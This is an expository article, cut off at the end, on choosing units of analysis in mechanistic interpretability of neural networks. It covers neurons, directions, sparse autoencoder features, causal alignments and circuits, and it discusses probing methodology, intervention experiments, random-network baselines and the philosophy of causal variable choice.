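# Choosing units of analysis inside neural networks: neurons, directions, sparse autoencoder features, causal alignments and circuits

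## A network's internal numbers and the missing list of variables

A neural network is a computer program that performs a sequence of arithmetic operations. Engineers choose the operations (the architecture), and a training procedure adjusts the constants in them (the parameters) until the outputs fit the training data. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have billions of parameters. When a model processes a text, it also computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour using its parameters and activations, not just its inputs and outputs.

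Researchers can read every activation in a network exactly and change any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that, in one sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. But they still need to divide those facts into parts that a person can reason about. To give an explanation of the form "the model refused because X was high", a researcher needs an X, and the architecture doesn't come with a list of candidates. *Unit* is the neutral word for anything that researchers propose as such a part, from a single number to a whole subnetwork.

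### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is simply a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in the 2020 model GPT-3, and each layer adds something to it. Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions:

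h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

At any depth, the vector equals the original token vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. After the last layer, a final matrix turns this sum into a score for each possible next token.

The attention block moves information between positions through several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of what it extracts from the vectors there, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. For example, a model continuing "The secretaries near the cars" with a verb predicts the verb from the stream at "cars", so attention must bring over the information that the subject is plural.

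The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) handles each position separately:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ turns the residual-stream vector into a longer one, typically four times as long. The function σ then acts on each entry separately. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix W₂ maps the result back to the original length. A *neuron* is one entry of the long vector, measured after σ.

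Any of these lists of numbers is an activation vector, such as the residual stream at one position after one layer, or all the neurons of one MLP block at one position. It is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. The coordinates of the MLP's hidden layer are called a privileged basis because σ acts on each of them separately. In theory, the residual stream has no privileged basis. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) notes that rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would change the numbers in its coordinates but not the network's behaviour. However, Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that the stream's coordinates do have some special significance in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm.

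### Overwriting an activation

An intervention replaces an activation with a value the researcher chooses, and the rest of the network then runs with that value. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) sorts interventions partly by where the new value comes from. An *ablation* inserts zero, or the activation's average over many inputs, to destroy whatever information was there. An *interchange intervention* inserts the value that the same activation has on a different input.

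For the verb example, a researcher would run the model on "The secretary near the cars" and store one activation, then run the model on "The secretaries near the cars" with the stored value in place of the same activation. If the model now prefers "has" to "have", that activation affects whether the verb is singular or plural. The standard measure of the effect is some score of the output without the intervention, such as the probability of "have", minus the same score with it.

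Ablation shows that the network's output depends on a unit, but it sets the unit to zero, a value the unit may never take in ordinary use. An interchange intervention inserts a value that the network actually produces, to test what that value contributes. A null result from either method is hard to interpret because other attention heads sometimes compensate for an ablated one, as Mueller and colleagues note.

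### The comparison with a compiled program

Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares reverse engineering a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program. A compiler translates human-readable source code into machine instructions. In this analogy, a network's parameters correspond to the machine instructions, its architecture to the processor, and its activations to the program's memory.

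*The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) lists variable types, function boundaries and control structures among the information lost in compilation. Comments and variable names are usually lost too. But the places where the program keeps its values survive, and a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code back into something like source code, can often work out where a variable sits and how many bytes it takes up. It can misjudge where a variable ends. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (Chen, Lacomis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a three-byte array followed by one byte of padding and then an integer. The decompiler finds where both variables begin, but it cannot tell whether the array has three bytes or four.

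Olah argues that a reverse engineer has to segment the memory into variables before asking what each one means. The statement y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are. Similarly, a network parameter describes how one activation affects another, so it means nothing to a reader who does not know what those activations represent. Segmenting memory is fairly easy in ordinary programs, partly because processors have operations that act on whole bytes, which encourages programmers to keep related information together. Olah suggests that σ similarly favours one meaning per neuron, though often not strongly enough.

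The comparison with a compiled program is limited because a trained network never had an original list of variables. A compiled program had one in its source code, so Chen and colleagues could train a model to guess the lost names and check its guesses against the developer's. They matched 66.4% of the time.

The other difference is that a program's registers stay in place, and each instruction that uses a register contains its address, even if the program reuses that register for one variable after another. In a network, what a location stands for may change in the middle of a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction in the activations of Google's Gemma 3 model that separates factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through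 a vacuum. The direction separated them cleanly when the prompt contained nothing else. After a short exchange in which the user announced "opposite day", the false answers fell on the "factual" side.

The original direction may have tracked the answer the model was expected to give, rather than factuality. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new direction on examples with and without the opposite-day prompt. It still worked for general questions, but after a scripted conversation about machine consciousness, it reversed for questions on that topic, such as whether the model has conscious experiences. A better direction might have stayed consistent, but the experiment shows that we can't assume a location found in one context keeps its meaning in another.

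### Two circuits, one behaviour

A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a set of possible values and a function that computes its value from other variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a constant and running the rest of the model as before. A network is already a causal model, with every activation as a variable. Researchers hope to find a much smaller one that describes the same network.

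Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, show with a few bits why the choice of variables is a problem. Their example comes from a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that both consist of matching objects or both of different ones. Let a1 and a2 encode the first pair and a3 and a4 the second, and let XNOR be the function that returns 1 if its two bits are equal and 0 if they differ. One circuit for the task is

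B1 = XNOR(a1, a2)

B2 = XNOR(a3, a4)

output = XNOR(B1, B2)

A recoded circuit keeps the first variable and stores something else in the second:

D1 = XNOR(a1, a2)

D2 = XNOR(XNOR(a1, a2), XNOR(a3, a4))

output = D2

The two circuits give the same output on all sixteen possible inputs. They also hold the same information, since D1 equals B1, D2 equals XNOR(B1, B2), and B2 equals XNOR(D1, D2).

For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair differs and the second matches, so B1 = 0, B2 = 1 and the output is 0. The recoded circuit has D1 = 0 and D2 = 0, and also outputs 0. The table shows what happens when someone intervenes.

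| Operation on input 1, 0, 1, 1 | Original circuit | Recoded circuit |
|---|---|---|
| None | B1 = 0, B2 = 1, output 0 | D1 = 0, D2 = 0, output 0 |
| Set the second variable to 1 | B2 was 1 already, output 0 | D2 goes from 0 to 1, output 1 |
| Give the second variable its value from input 0, 0, 1, 0 | B2 goes from 1 to 0, output 1 | D2 stays 0, output 0 |
| Flip the first variable only | B1 goes from 0 to 1, output 1 | D1 goes from 0 to 1, output 0 |

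Changing only the second variable is a different experiment in each circuit. In the original, it means changing the result for the second pair while keeping the result for the first. In the recoded circuit, it means overwriting the final answer. In the last row, D1 perfectly records whether the first pair matches, but nothing downstream uses it.

The recoded circuit can imitate interventions on the original, but the imitations are clumsy because they change the wiring as well as the values. Holding B2 at 1 corresponds to making D2 compute XNOR(a1, a2). Holding B1 at 0 corresponds to setting D1 to 0 and making D2 compute the opposite of XNOR(a3, a4). Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that the recoded circuit implements the original's algorithm if such operations are allowed, but they grant that many people will feel strongly that it does not.

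With two bits, the dispute looks like a matter of taste because anyone can inspect the wiring. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, every invertible transformation of the activations gives another set of variables that carries exactly the same information, and nobody knows beforehand which set makes the computation simple.

### Five candidates

The most obvious unit is the individual neuron, because it is already a distinct part of the architecture. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron that helps choose between singular and plural verbs. Its positive examples are occurrences of the English word "it", and its negative examples are Russian nouns and pronouns. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features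 than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. "Feature" here means a property of the input that the network represents, but usage varies a lot. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the word to any subspace of a representation, whether or not it means anything.

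If neurons are the wrong coordinates, the variable may lie along a *direction*, a vector in activation space. Its value on an input is the projection of the activation onto that vector, which is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. There are infinitely many directions, so researchers need a method for choosing among them. They often start from a concept they already have in mind, as with factuality in Gemma.

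A *sparse autoencoder*, which needs no such concept, is a second network that researchers train to rebuild the first network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a *latent*, is a candidate variable.

To find a *causal alignment*, the researcher first writes down a small causal model, such as the XNOR circuit, and then searches for an invertible transformation of the activations under which interchange interventions on the network have the effects that the causal model predicts. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version in which the transformation is a learned rotation and the score is the share of interventions after which the network and the causal model give the same output.

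A *circuit* is a subgraph of the network's computation thought to produce some behaviour. Its nodes are units, and its edges are the influences between them. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that in pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, 18 neurons and a single attention head capture the main channel for subject-verb agreement. Researchers have to choose a kind of node before they can look for a circuit, so circuits partly depend on the other four candidates.

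Most studies pick one of the five units at the outset. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an analysis built on the wrong units is doomed, and gives the example of inspecting single neurons in a network that keeps its information in subspaces that do not line up with them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the unit as a hypothesis to test like any other. Such a test needs evidence that could count against the hypothesis. In the XNOR circuits, the obvious evidence cannot decide between the two sets of variables, since both carry the same information and both give the right output every time. Geiger and colleagues suggest that an explanation will carry over to new inputs if its variables are "native" to how the system works. This leaves open what would make variables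 native to a network, apart from a good match with something outside it.

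## What correlation leaves open, and the criteria proposed to fill the gap

The usual way to match an internal quantity with something outside the network is to train a *probe*, a small model that predicts an outside variable from activations. Suppose the variable is part of speech. The researcher takes a text in which people have tagged every word as a noun, a verb and so on, runs the network on it, and stores the activation vector h at each word. The network's own parameters stay fixed. The probe then learns to predict each word's tag from its stored vector. The simplest version, a linear probe, computes

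p(tag | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. The matrix A has one row per tag, and each row is a direction in activation space, so training a linear probe is also a way to find candidate directions. If the probe does well on text outside its training data, researchers call the property *decodable* from that layer.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes like this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with an older architecture than the transformer. A linear probe choosing among 45 part-of-speech tags was 97.2% accurate. Work from 2019 and 2020 showed that such accuracy alone does not establish that ELMo represents parts of speech, or that it uses them.

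### The probe may do the work itself

Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activations preserve everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. For example, a probe that can identify a word from its activations can memorise that "the" is a determiner.

To measure this, they invented control tasks. They drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so that "cat" might always be an adverb. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer did about as well as the linear probe on real tags (97.3%) but got 92.8% of the random ones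 right, for a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 entries to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy on the real task.

The choice of measure can also change conclusions about the network. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes words easier to identify.

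Other papers disagreed about the remedy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags do not look much like language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the tags to someone who already has the activations, which penalises probes that need a lot of effort to extract the tags. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues for considering accuracy and complexity together, because researchers can game either one on its own.

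Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could score well using position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers score higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

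### Decodable but not needed

A selective probe shows that the information is in the activations, but the network may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks on a task where a given property could not help. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. They took a standard dataset and kept only the sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help a network tell the three answers apart. They trained other networks on equally large samples with mixed tenses.

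Probes recovered tense about equally well after past-tense training and after mixed training. For one type of network, the accuracies were 82.8% and 82.9% respectively, where guessing gives 50%. The results for singular and plural subjects were similar.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, again with little difference between the two kinds of training. They also built an artificial task of judging whether two strings begin with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. A probe detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. The probe was less accurate on smaller networks, so spare capacity may partly explain why the networks encoded the "c".

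This study used small networks that were not transformers. But large language models have far more room for information they do not need on a given task, so there is little reason to expect the problem to go away.

### Removing what the probe found

If a network uses a property, then removing the property from its activations should hurt its performance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried this on BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. Their procedure starts with a linear classifier for the property. If the classifier relies on a direction w of length 1, they subtract the activation's component along it:

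h′ = h − (w · h)w

The projection of h′ onto w is zero, so that classifier no longer works. But another direction may still encode the property, so they train a new classifier on what is left and remove its directions too. They repeat this until the best classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common label, then pass the result to BERT's word-prediction layer.

Removing many directions could lower BERT's accuracy whatever those directions contained, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. Before any removal, BERT got about 94% of the words right.

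| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
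| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT's predictions depend heavily on parts of speech. Phrase boundaries are easy to decode, but removing them did not harm the predictions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with importance to the predictions (0.085, p = 0.871). Six properties are too few to show that accuracy and importance are unrelated in general, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a property can be decodable at a layer without affecting later computation.

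Some of the rows are weaker evidence than they look. BERT's activation vectors have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage as removing syntactic relations. The phrase-boundary result also comes from a setting in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which this test would miss because it changed only the last layer.

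### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims using Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, with the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, refusal is decodable there, but this does not show that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has found a causal effect under the conditions of the test. A stronger claim is that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will work the same way on new attempts to get round the model's safeguards. At the top of the hierarchy are counterfactual claims about a single case, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it complied with.

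Hu and colleagues divide the path from observation to mechanism into more steps, drawing on the history of neuroscience. A researcher has to ask which kind of unit explains the behaviour, whether the network uses the information in it, what job the unit does, how the jobs depend on each other, and what stays the same when the conditions or the particular network change. The last answer may show that the original unit was the wrong choice, and then the process starts again. The result of each step also depends on how the researcher measured it. Hu and colleagues don't expect a single study to answer all of these questions or to take them in order.

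They give an example from human vision, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how people categorise the object. They give the same warning about probes in neural networks that Ravichander and Elazar gave in 2020.

### Use and role

*Causal use* is the criterion that follows most directly from the removal experiments. It requires that changing a unit changes what the network does, which ablations and interchange interventions both test. This criterion admits too much. In the BERT experiment, removing 585 random directions cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 56%, but nobody would call those directions variables of the network.

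Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from *causal role*. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing a certain brain region disrupts singing at once. After permanent damage to the region, the birds lose their song but later recover it. The temporary silencing disturbed other parts of the circuit, so researchers could not infer from its effect what the region itself contributes. To test a role, a researcher has to say in advance what operation the unit performs, then predict which later quantities an intervention will change, how they will change, and which will stay the same.

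A unit can pass such a test under the wrong description. Suppose a researcher claims that a unit carries the subject's number (singular or plural) to the verb. Swapping in its value from "secretaries" makes "have" more likely than "has", and swapping in its value from "secretary" does the reverse. But a unit that only registers whether the noun ends in "s" would give the same results. The researcher would need nouns like "children" to distinguish the two descriptions. Joshi and colleagues make the general point using sentiment and topic. If the two always change together in the data, no analysis of that data can show which one a unit represents.

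### Completeness, uniqueness and atomicity

A unit can have a clear role and still explain only a small part of the behaviour. *Completeness* concerns how much the chosen units leave out. One test is to ablate everything else and see whether the behaviour remains. Another is to rebuild the activations from the units alone and measure how much worse the network performs with them. But a bad choice of units can be trivially complete. The full set of neurons in an MLP block leaves out nothing that the hidden layer contains, and neither does any rotation of the neuron basis. In the XNOR example, the original and recoded circuits are both complete.

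*Uniqueness* is harder to achieve. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical errors in interpretability, gives a very small example. A network receives one bit, X, and copies it twice:

A = X

B = X

output = A or B

The output is still always right when the researcher removes B by setting it to 0, and also when the researcher removes A instead. By this test, "A does it" and "B does it" are equally good explanations. They are also the same size, so preferring the smaller one does not help, and no rule that treats A and B alike can choose between them. An interchange intervention settles the question. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the real output becomes 1, but the explanation with only B predicts 0. The same experiment on B rules out the explanation with only A, which leaves only the explanation with both copies.

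Redundancy like this occurs in real brains. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on mice that were preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced a motor area in one hemisphere, the preparatory activity there soon recovered, but it did not recover in time when they silenced the area in both hemispheres. Either side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other. The interventions to try are obvious in the two-copy network, but in a large network the backup may work only on some inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding the right interventions as an open problem.

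Stability is a weaker version of uniqueness. A method is stable if it finds the same units when it is rerun from a different random starting point, or when the whole network is retrained. Hu and colleagues cite work on circuits in which the components changed with training and model size while the overall algorithm stayed fairly constant. In that case, the algorithm may be a better unit than the components. But a method can also be stable because it doesn't test how the network uses the activations. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and it returns the same directions every time it is run on the same activations, whether or not the network uses them.

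*Atomicity* means that a unit has no parts that the network uses as separate variables. To test for it, a researcher tries to split the unit. If one half affects the verb, the other half affects the choice of pronoun, and the two can vary independently, the researcher should probably count two units. But units can also be too small. In the program statement y = x + 5, the bits of x cannot be split further, yet someone who took them as the variables would have to describe addition as a long series of carries, and would miss that the program is adding 5.

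### Prediction and short description

A good set of variables should also let researchers predict what happens on new inputs, especially unusual ones, and under interventions that weren't used to find the units. Joshi and colleagues list the common failures. In one, a probe reaches high accuracy, but pushing the activations along the same direction does not reliably change behaviour. In another, an ablation suppresses a behaviour on the test prompts, but the circuit is brittle on different ones.

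This is probably the most demanding of the criteria, since the wrong description in the "secretaries" example would fail as soon as someone tried "children". But if prediction were the only criterion, an exact copy of the network would score perfectly without explaining anything, because it gives the right answer for every input and every intervention.

The copy isn't brief, and an explanation should be much shorter than the thing it explains, whether researchers count variables, connections or bits. The minimum-description-length approach to probes is one version of this idea. But in the two-copy network, "output = A" is shorter than "output = A or B" and correct on every ordinary input, even though it leaves out half the mechanism. Length is useful for choosing between explanations that predict equally well across a wide range of interventions. If the range is narrow, the shortest explanation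 may be short because it omits part of the mechanism.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal significantly predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

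*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests a version of BERT with random parameters, which has learned nothing. The experiment fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and checked many directions in its activations for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were statistically "significant", and a simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance. An ordinary correction for multiple tests would deal with the correlations. The harder cases are results far above chance but no better than the same method achieves on a network with random parameters.

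The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis on B random copies of the network as well as on the real one. If k of the random copies score at least as high as the real network, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so this much is enough to reach the usual 0.05 threshold. The paper applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random copies each:

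- **Film reviews.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin. None was significantly better than probes on random copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies.
- **Places.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in pythia-160m, a small open language model. The word vectors alone, before any layer had acted on them, already explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. By the final layers, the trained model did clearly better than the random version.

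This test measures how much the trained layers add, so the information can be present even when the test fails. For example, the word vectors already contain much of what a probe needs to identify parts of speech, and random layers preserve it. Researchers can also randomise only some of the layers, rotate the activations or shuffle the labels, and each of these baselines tests something slightly different.

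A variable that nothing in the trained network uses, like D1 in the recoded XNOR circuit, would still pass easily if random networks almost never computed it. The problem also extends beyond probes, since the paper cites studies in which sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal alignments produced plausible explanations of random networks.

### Criteria that depend on the goal

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a common form for several of these tests. A researcher chooses a set of questions about the network, a set of explanations to consider, and a measure of error. The questions can be about ordinary behaviour ("what does it output here?") or about interventions ("what would it output if this activation were 3?"). The score of an explanation e is its average error:

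L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

For a probe, the questions are about the labels of inputs, the explanations are linear maps from activations to labels, and the error L(e) is how often the map gives the wrong label. For a circuit, the explanations are subgraphs, and the error is how much the network's output changes when everything outside the subgraph is ablated. For a causal alignment, the questions are interchange interventions, and the error is the share of them that the causal model gets wrong.

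If a single explanation has the lowest error, the task is *identifiable*. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them. It argues that most current tasks are not identifiable. With probes, the cause is often that too many different models fit the same data, and a narrower set of candidate explanations would help. With circuit searches, the network often has several sufficient pathways, and asking about more kinds of intervention would help. When some explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can only rule explanations out.

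Under this approach, no single explanation is correct for all purposes, but once the researcher has fixed the questions, candidate explanations and error measure, the network determines which explanation is best. Researchers can still choose a set-up that favours the answer they want, but they would have to state that choice openly, and a reader could then see, for instance, that only three hypotheses were considered.

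Mueller and colleagues similarly argue, in their survey of the units that researchers use, that the best unit depends on the goal of the study. A direction learned from labelled examples may be enough to detect a known behaviour. But when nobody has a hypothesis about how a network does something, a researcher who wants to find out needs a method that does not start from labels.

### Representation and the possibility of error

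The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who co-wrote the XNOR example, proposed three conditions for saying that part of a language model *represents* a property. The part must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe can provide evidence about the first condition, and an intervention can provide evidence about the second.

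The condition about error is less familiar in machine learning. Suppose a model continues "The secretary near the cars" with "have". If a unit represents the number of the subject, a good explanation of the mistake would be that the unit had the value for "plural" when the subject was singular, and the model then used that value in the normal way. Without this condition, a researcher could always redescribe the unit as tracking whatever it happened to respond to, such as "singular subjects, except near the word 'cars'", and no response would ever count as an error.

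These conditions help to judge a claim about a particular unit and a particular property, but they do not provide a way to divide the network into units. That problem is closer to what philosophers of science call variable choice.

### Variable choice in philosophy

In the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, X causes Y if some intervention that changes X would also change Y, given suitable background conditions. Applying the account requires first choosing a list of variables, and different lists can lead to different conclusions about what causes what.

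Interventionists therefore want rules for good variables. A common one is that it should be clear what an intervention on the variable would be. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses the standard bad example, total cholesterol. It is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have different effects on heart disease. A total of 200 could be 130 LDL and 70 HDL, or 160 LDL and 40 HDL, so "set total cholesterol to 200" describes many different interventions with different results. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* notes that the total might still be a good variable for a disease that depended only on the total. Whether a variable is suitable can therefore depend on which effect it is meant to explain.

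The same rule applies to networks. Many activation vectors have the same projection onto a given direction. If the network's behavior depends on which of them the researcher inserts, the direction is ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol. Researchers usually avoid this ambiguity by changing the activation only along that direction. This makes the experiment precise, but it doesn't show that the direction was the right variable.

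A deeper difficulty is that two sets of variables can both describe the same system correctly. Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, gave an example, and Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extended the result to a general class of linear models. A small linear case shows how it can happen. Let e1 and e2 be independent outside influences, and let

x1 = e1

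x2 = x1 + e2

Here x1 causes x2. Now describe the same system with y1 = x1 and y2 = x2 − x1. Then

y1 = e1

y2 = e2

and neither variable causes the other. Anyone can translate between the descriptions without losing information. Holding x2 at a constant c is a simple intervention in the first description, but in the second it means making y2 compute c − y1. Holding y2 at c is simple in the second, but in the first it means keeping the influence of x1 on x2 and replacing only e2. Each description makes its own interventions look natural and the other's look contrived, as with the two XNOR circuits.

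The title of Eberhardt's paper refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. "Grue" means, roughly, green until some date and blue after it. The word sounds artificial, but someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

Eberhardt examines how far interventions or a preference for simplicity can help choose between sets of variables. In the small example, a preference for fewer causal links would select y1 and y2. But if x1 is the dose of a drug and x2 is a patient's blood pressure, y1 and y2 hide the drug's effect on blood pressure. A doctor would prefer x1 and x2 because people can measure blood pressure directly and want to control it. This reason is much weaker in a network, where researchers can read or overwrite any combination of activations about as easily as any other, so ease of manipulation does little to narrow the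 choice.

Franklin-Hall (2014) raises a related objection in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*. Franklin-Hall argues that interventionism does not effectively constrain which variables an explanation may use. Contrary to what some philosophers had claimed, it therefore does not show why the fairly abstract explanations of biology, psychology or economics are sometimes the best ones available. Interpretability researchers who hope that interventions alone will reveal the right level of description face the same objection.

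### Is the choice subjective?

One reaction is to accept that the choice of variables is subjective and will remain so. On this view, causal methods can be applied only after someone has chosen the variables, and they cannot check that choice. If a researcher says that an attention head makes a model "truthful", someone had to decide what counts as truthful. Methods that find units without labels also depend on the researcher's judgment, because the researcher still chose the data, the form of the units and the penalty for complexity, and probably judged the method by whether its results looked sensible. The practical advice is therefore to define variables in words that others can apply, have people check many examples by hand, and publish the checking procedure with the code.

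The advice is good, and the argument is right that no theorem picks the variables. But the argument proves less than it seems to, because a researcher can be free to choose a goal without being free to decide what best achieves it. If the goal is to predict the effects of interventions, some variables will do this well over many inputs and others will fail, whatever the researcher prefers. For example, the "factual" direction that Lampinen and colleagues chose in Gemma reversed after a conversation about opposite day, which was evidence against their choice.

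The tests may leave more than one set of variables. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will never reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, two descriptions of a network may match on every test so far but predict different results for a new kind of intervention. Until an intervention distinguishes them, the reasonable claim is that the evidence supports either description, even if one is easier to put into words.

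## Individual neurons as units

Individual neurons are obvious candidates for native variables because the activation function σ acts on each of them separately. But most interpretability researchers moved away from them in the early 2020s because so many neurons looked polysemantic. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

### Rotating a hidden layer

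A network with two neurons is enough to show why these coordinates are special. Let x be the input, and let

a1 = ReLU(x)

a2 = ReLU(−x)

output = a1 + a2

For x = 3, the neurons' activations are 3 and 0, and for x = −3 they are 0 and 3. The output is 3 in both cases because this network computes the absolute value of x.

Now suppose someone rotates the hidden layer by 45 degrees before ReLU acts, and rotates it back afterwards. Before ReLU, the layer holds the pair (x, −x). In the rotated coordinates, this pair is

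((x − x)/√2, (−x − x)/√2) = (0, −√2x)

For x = 3, the second number is negative, so ReLU sets it to 0 and the output is 0. For x = −3, the pair is (0, 3√2), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back gives (−3, 3), which also sums to 0. The rotated network outputs 0 for every x. Without ReLU, the two rotations would cancel and leave the function unchanged.

The only linear changes of coordinates compatible with ReLU are reordering the neurons and multiplying a neuron's input by a positive constant, which the outgoing weights can undo. In theory, the residual stream allows any rotation.

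This argument applies only at the point where σ acts. Later layers receive the neurons' activations through W₂, which can mix them in any proportion. In the example, the output depends only on the sum a1 + a2, which is the absolute value of x, and neither neuron equals that value on its own. So each neuron is a step in the computation, but the rest of the network may use a combination of several neurons.

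### The gated neuron

Many current language models use a gated MLP block called SwiGLU. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives its formula as

MLP(h) = W_down(σ(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Here σ is the Swish function, z/(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z. In between, it dips to about −0.28. Each neuron has one row g of W_gate, one row u of W_up and one column d of W_down, and it adds

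σ(g · h)(u · h)d

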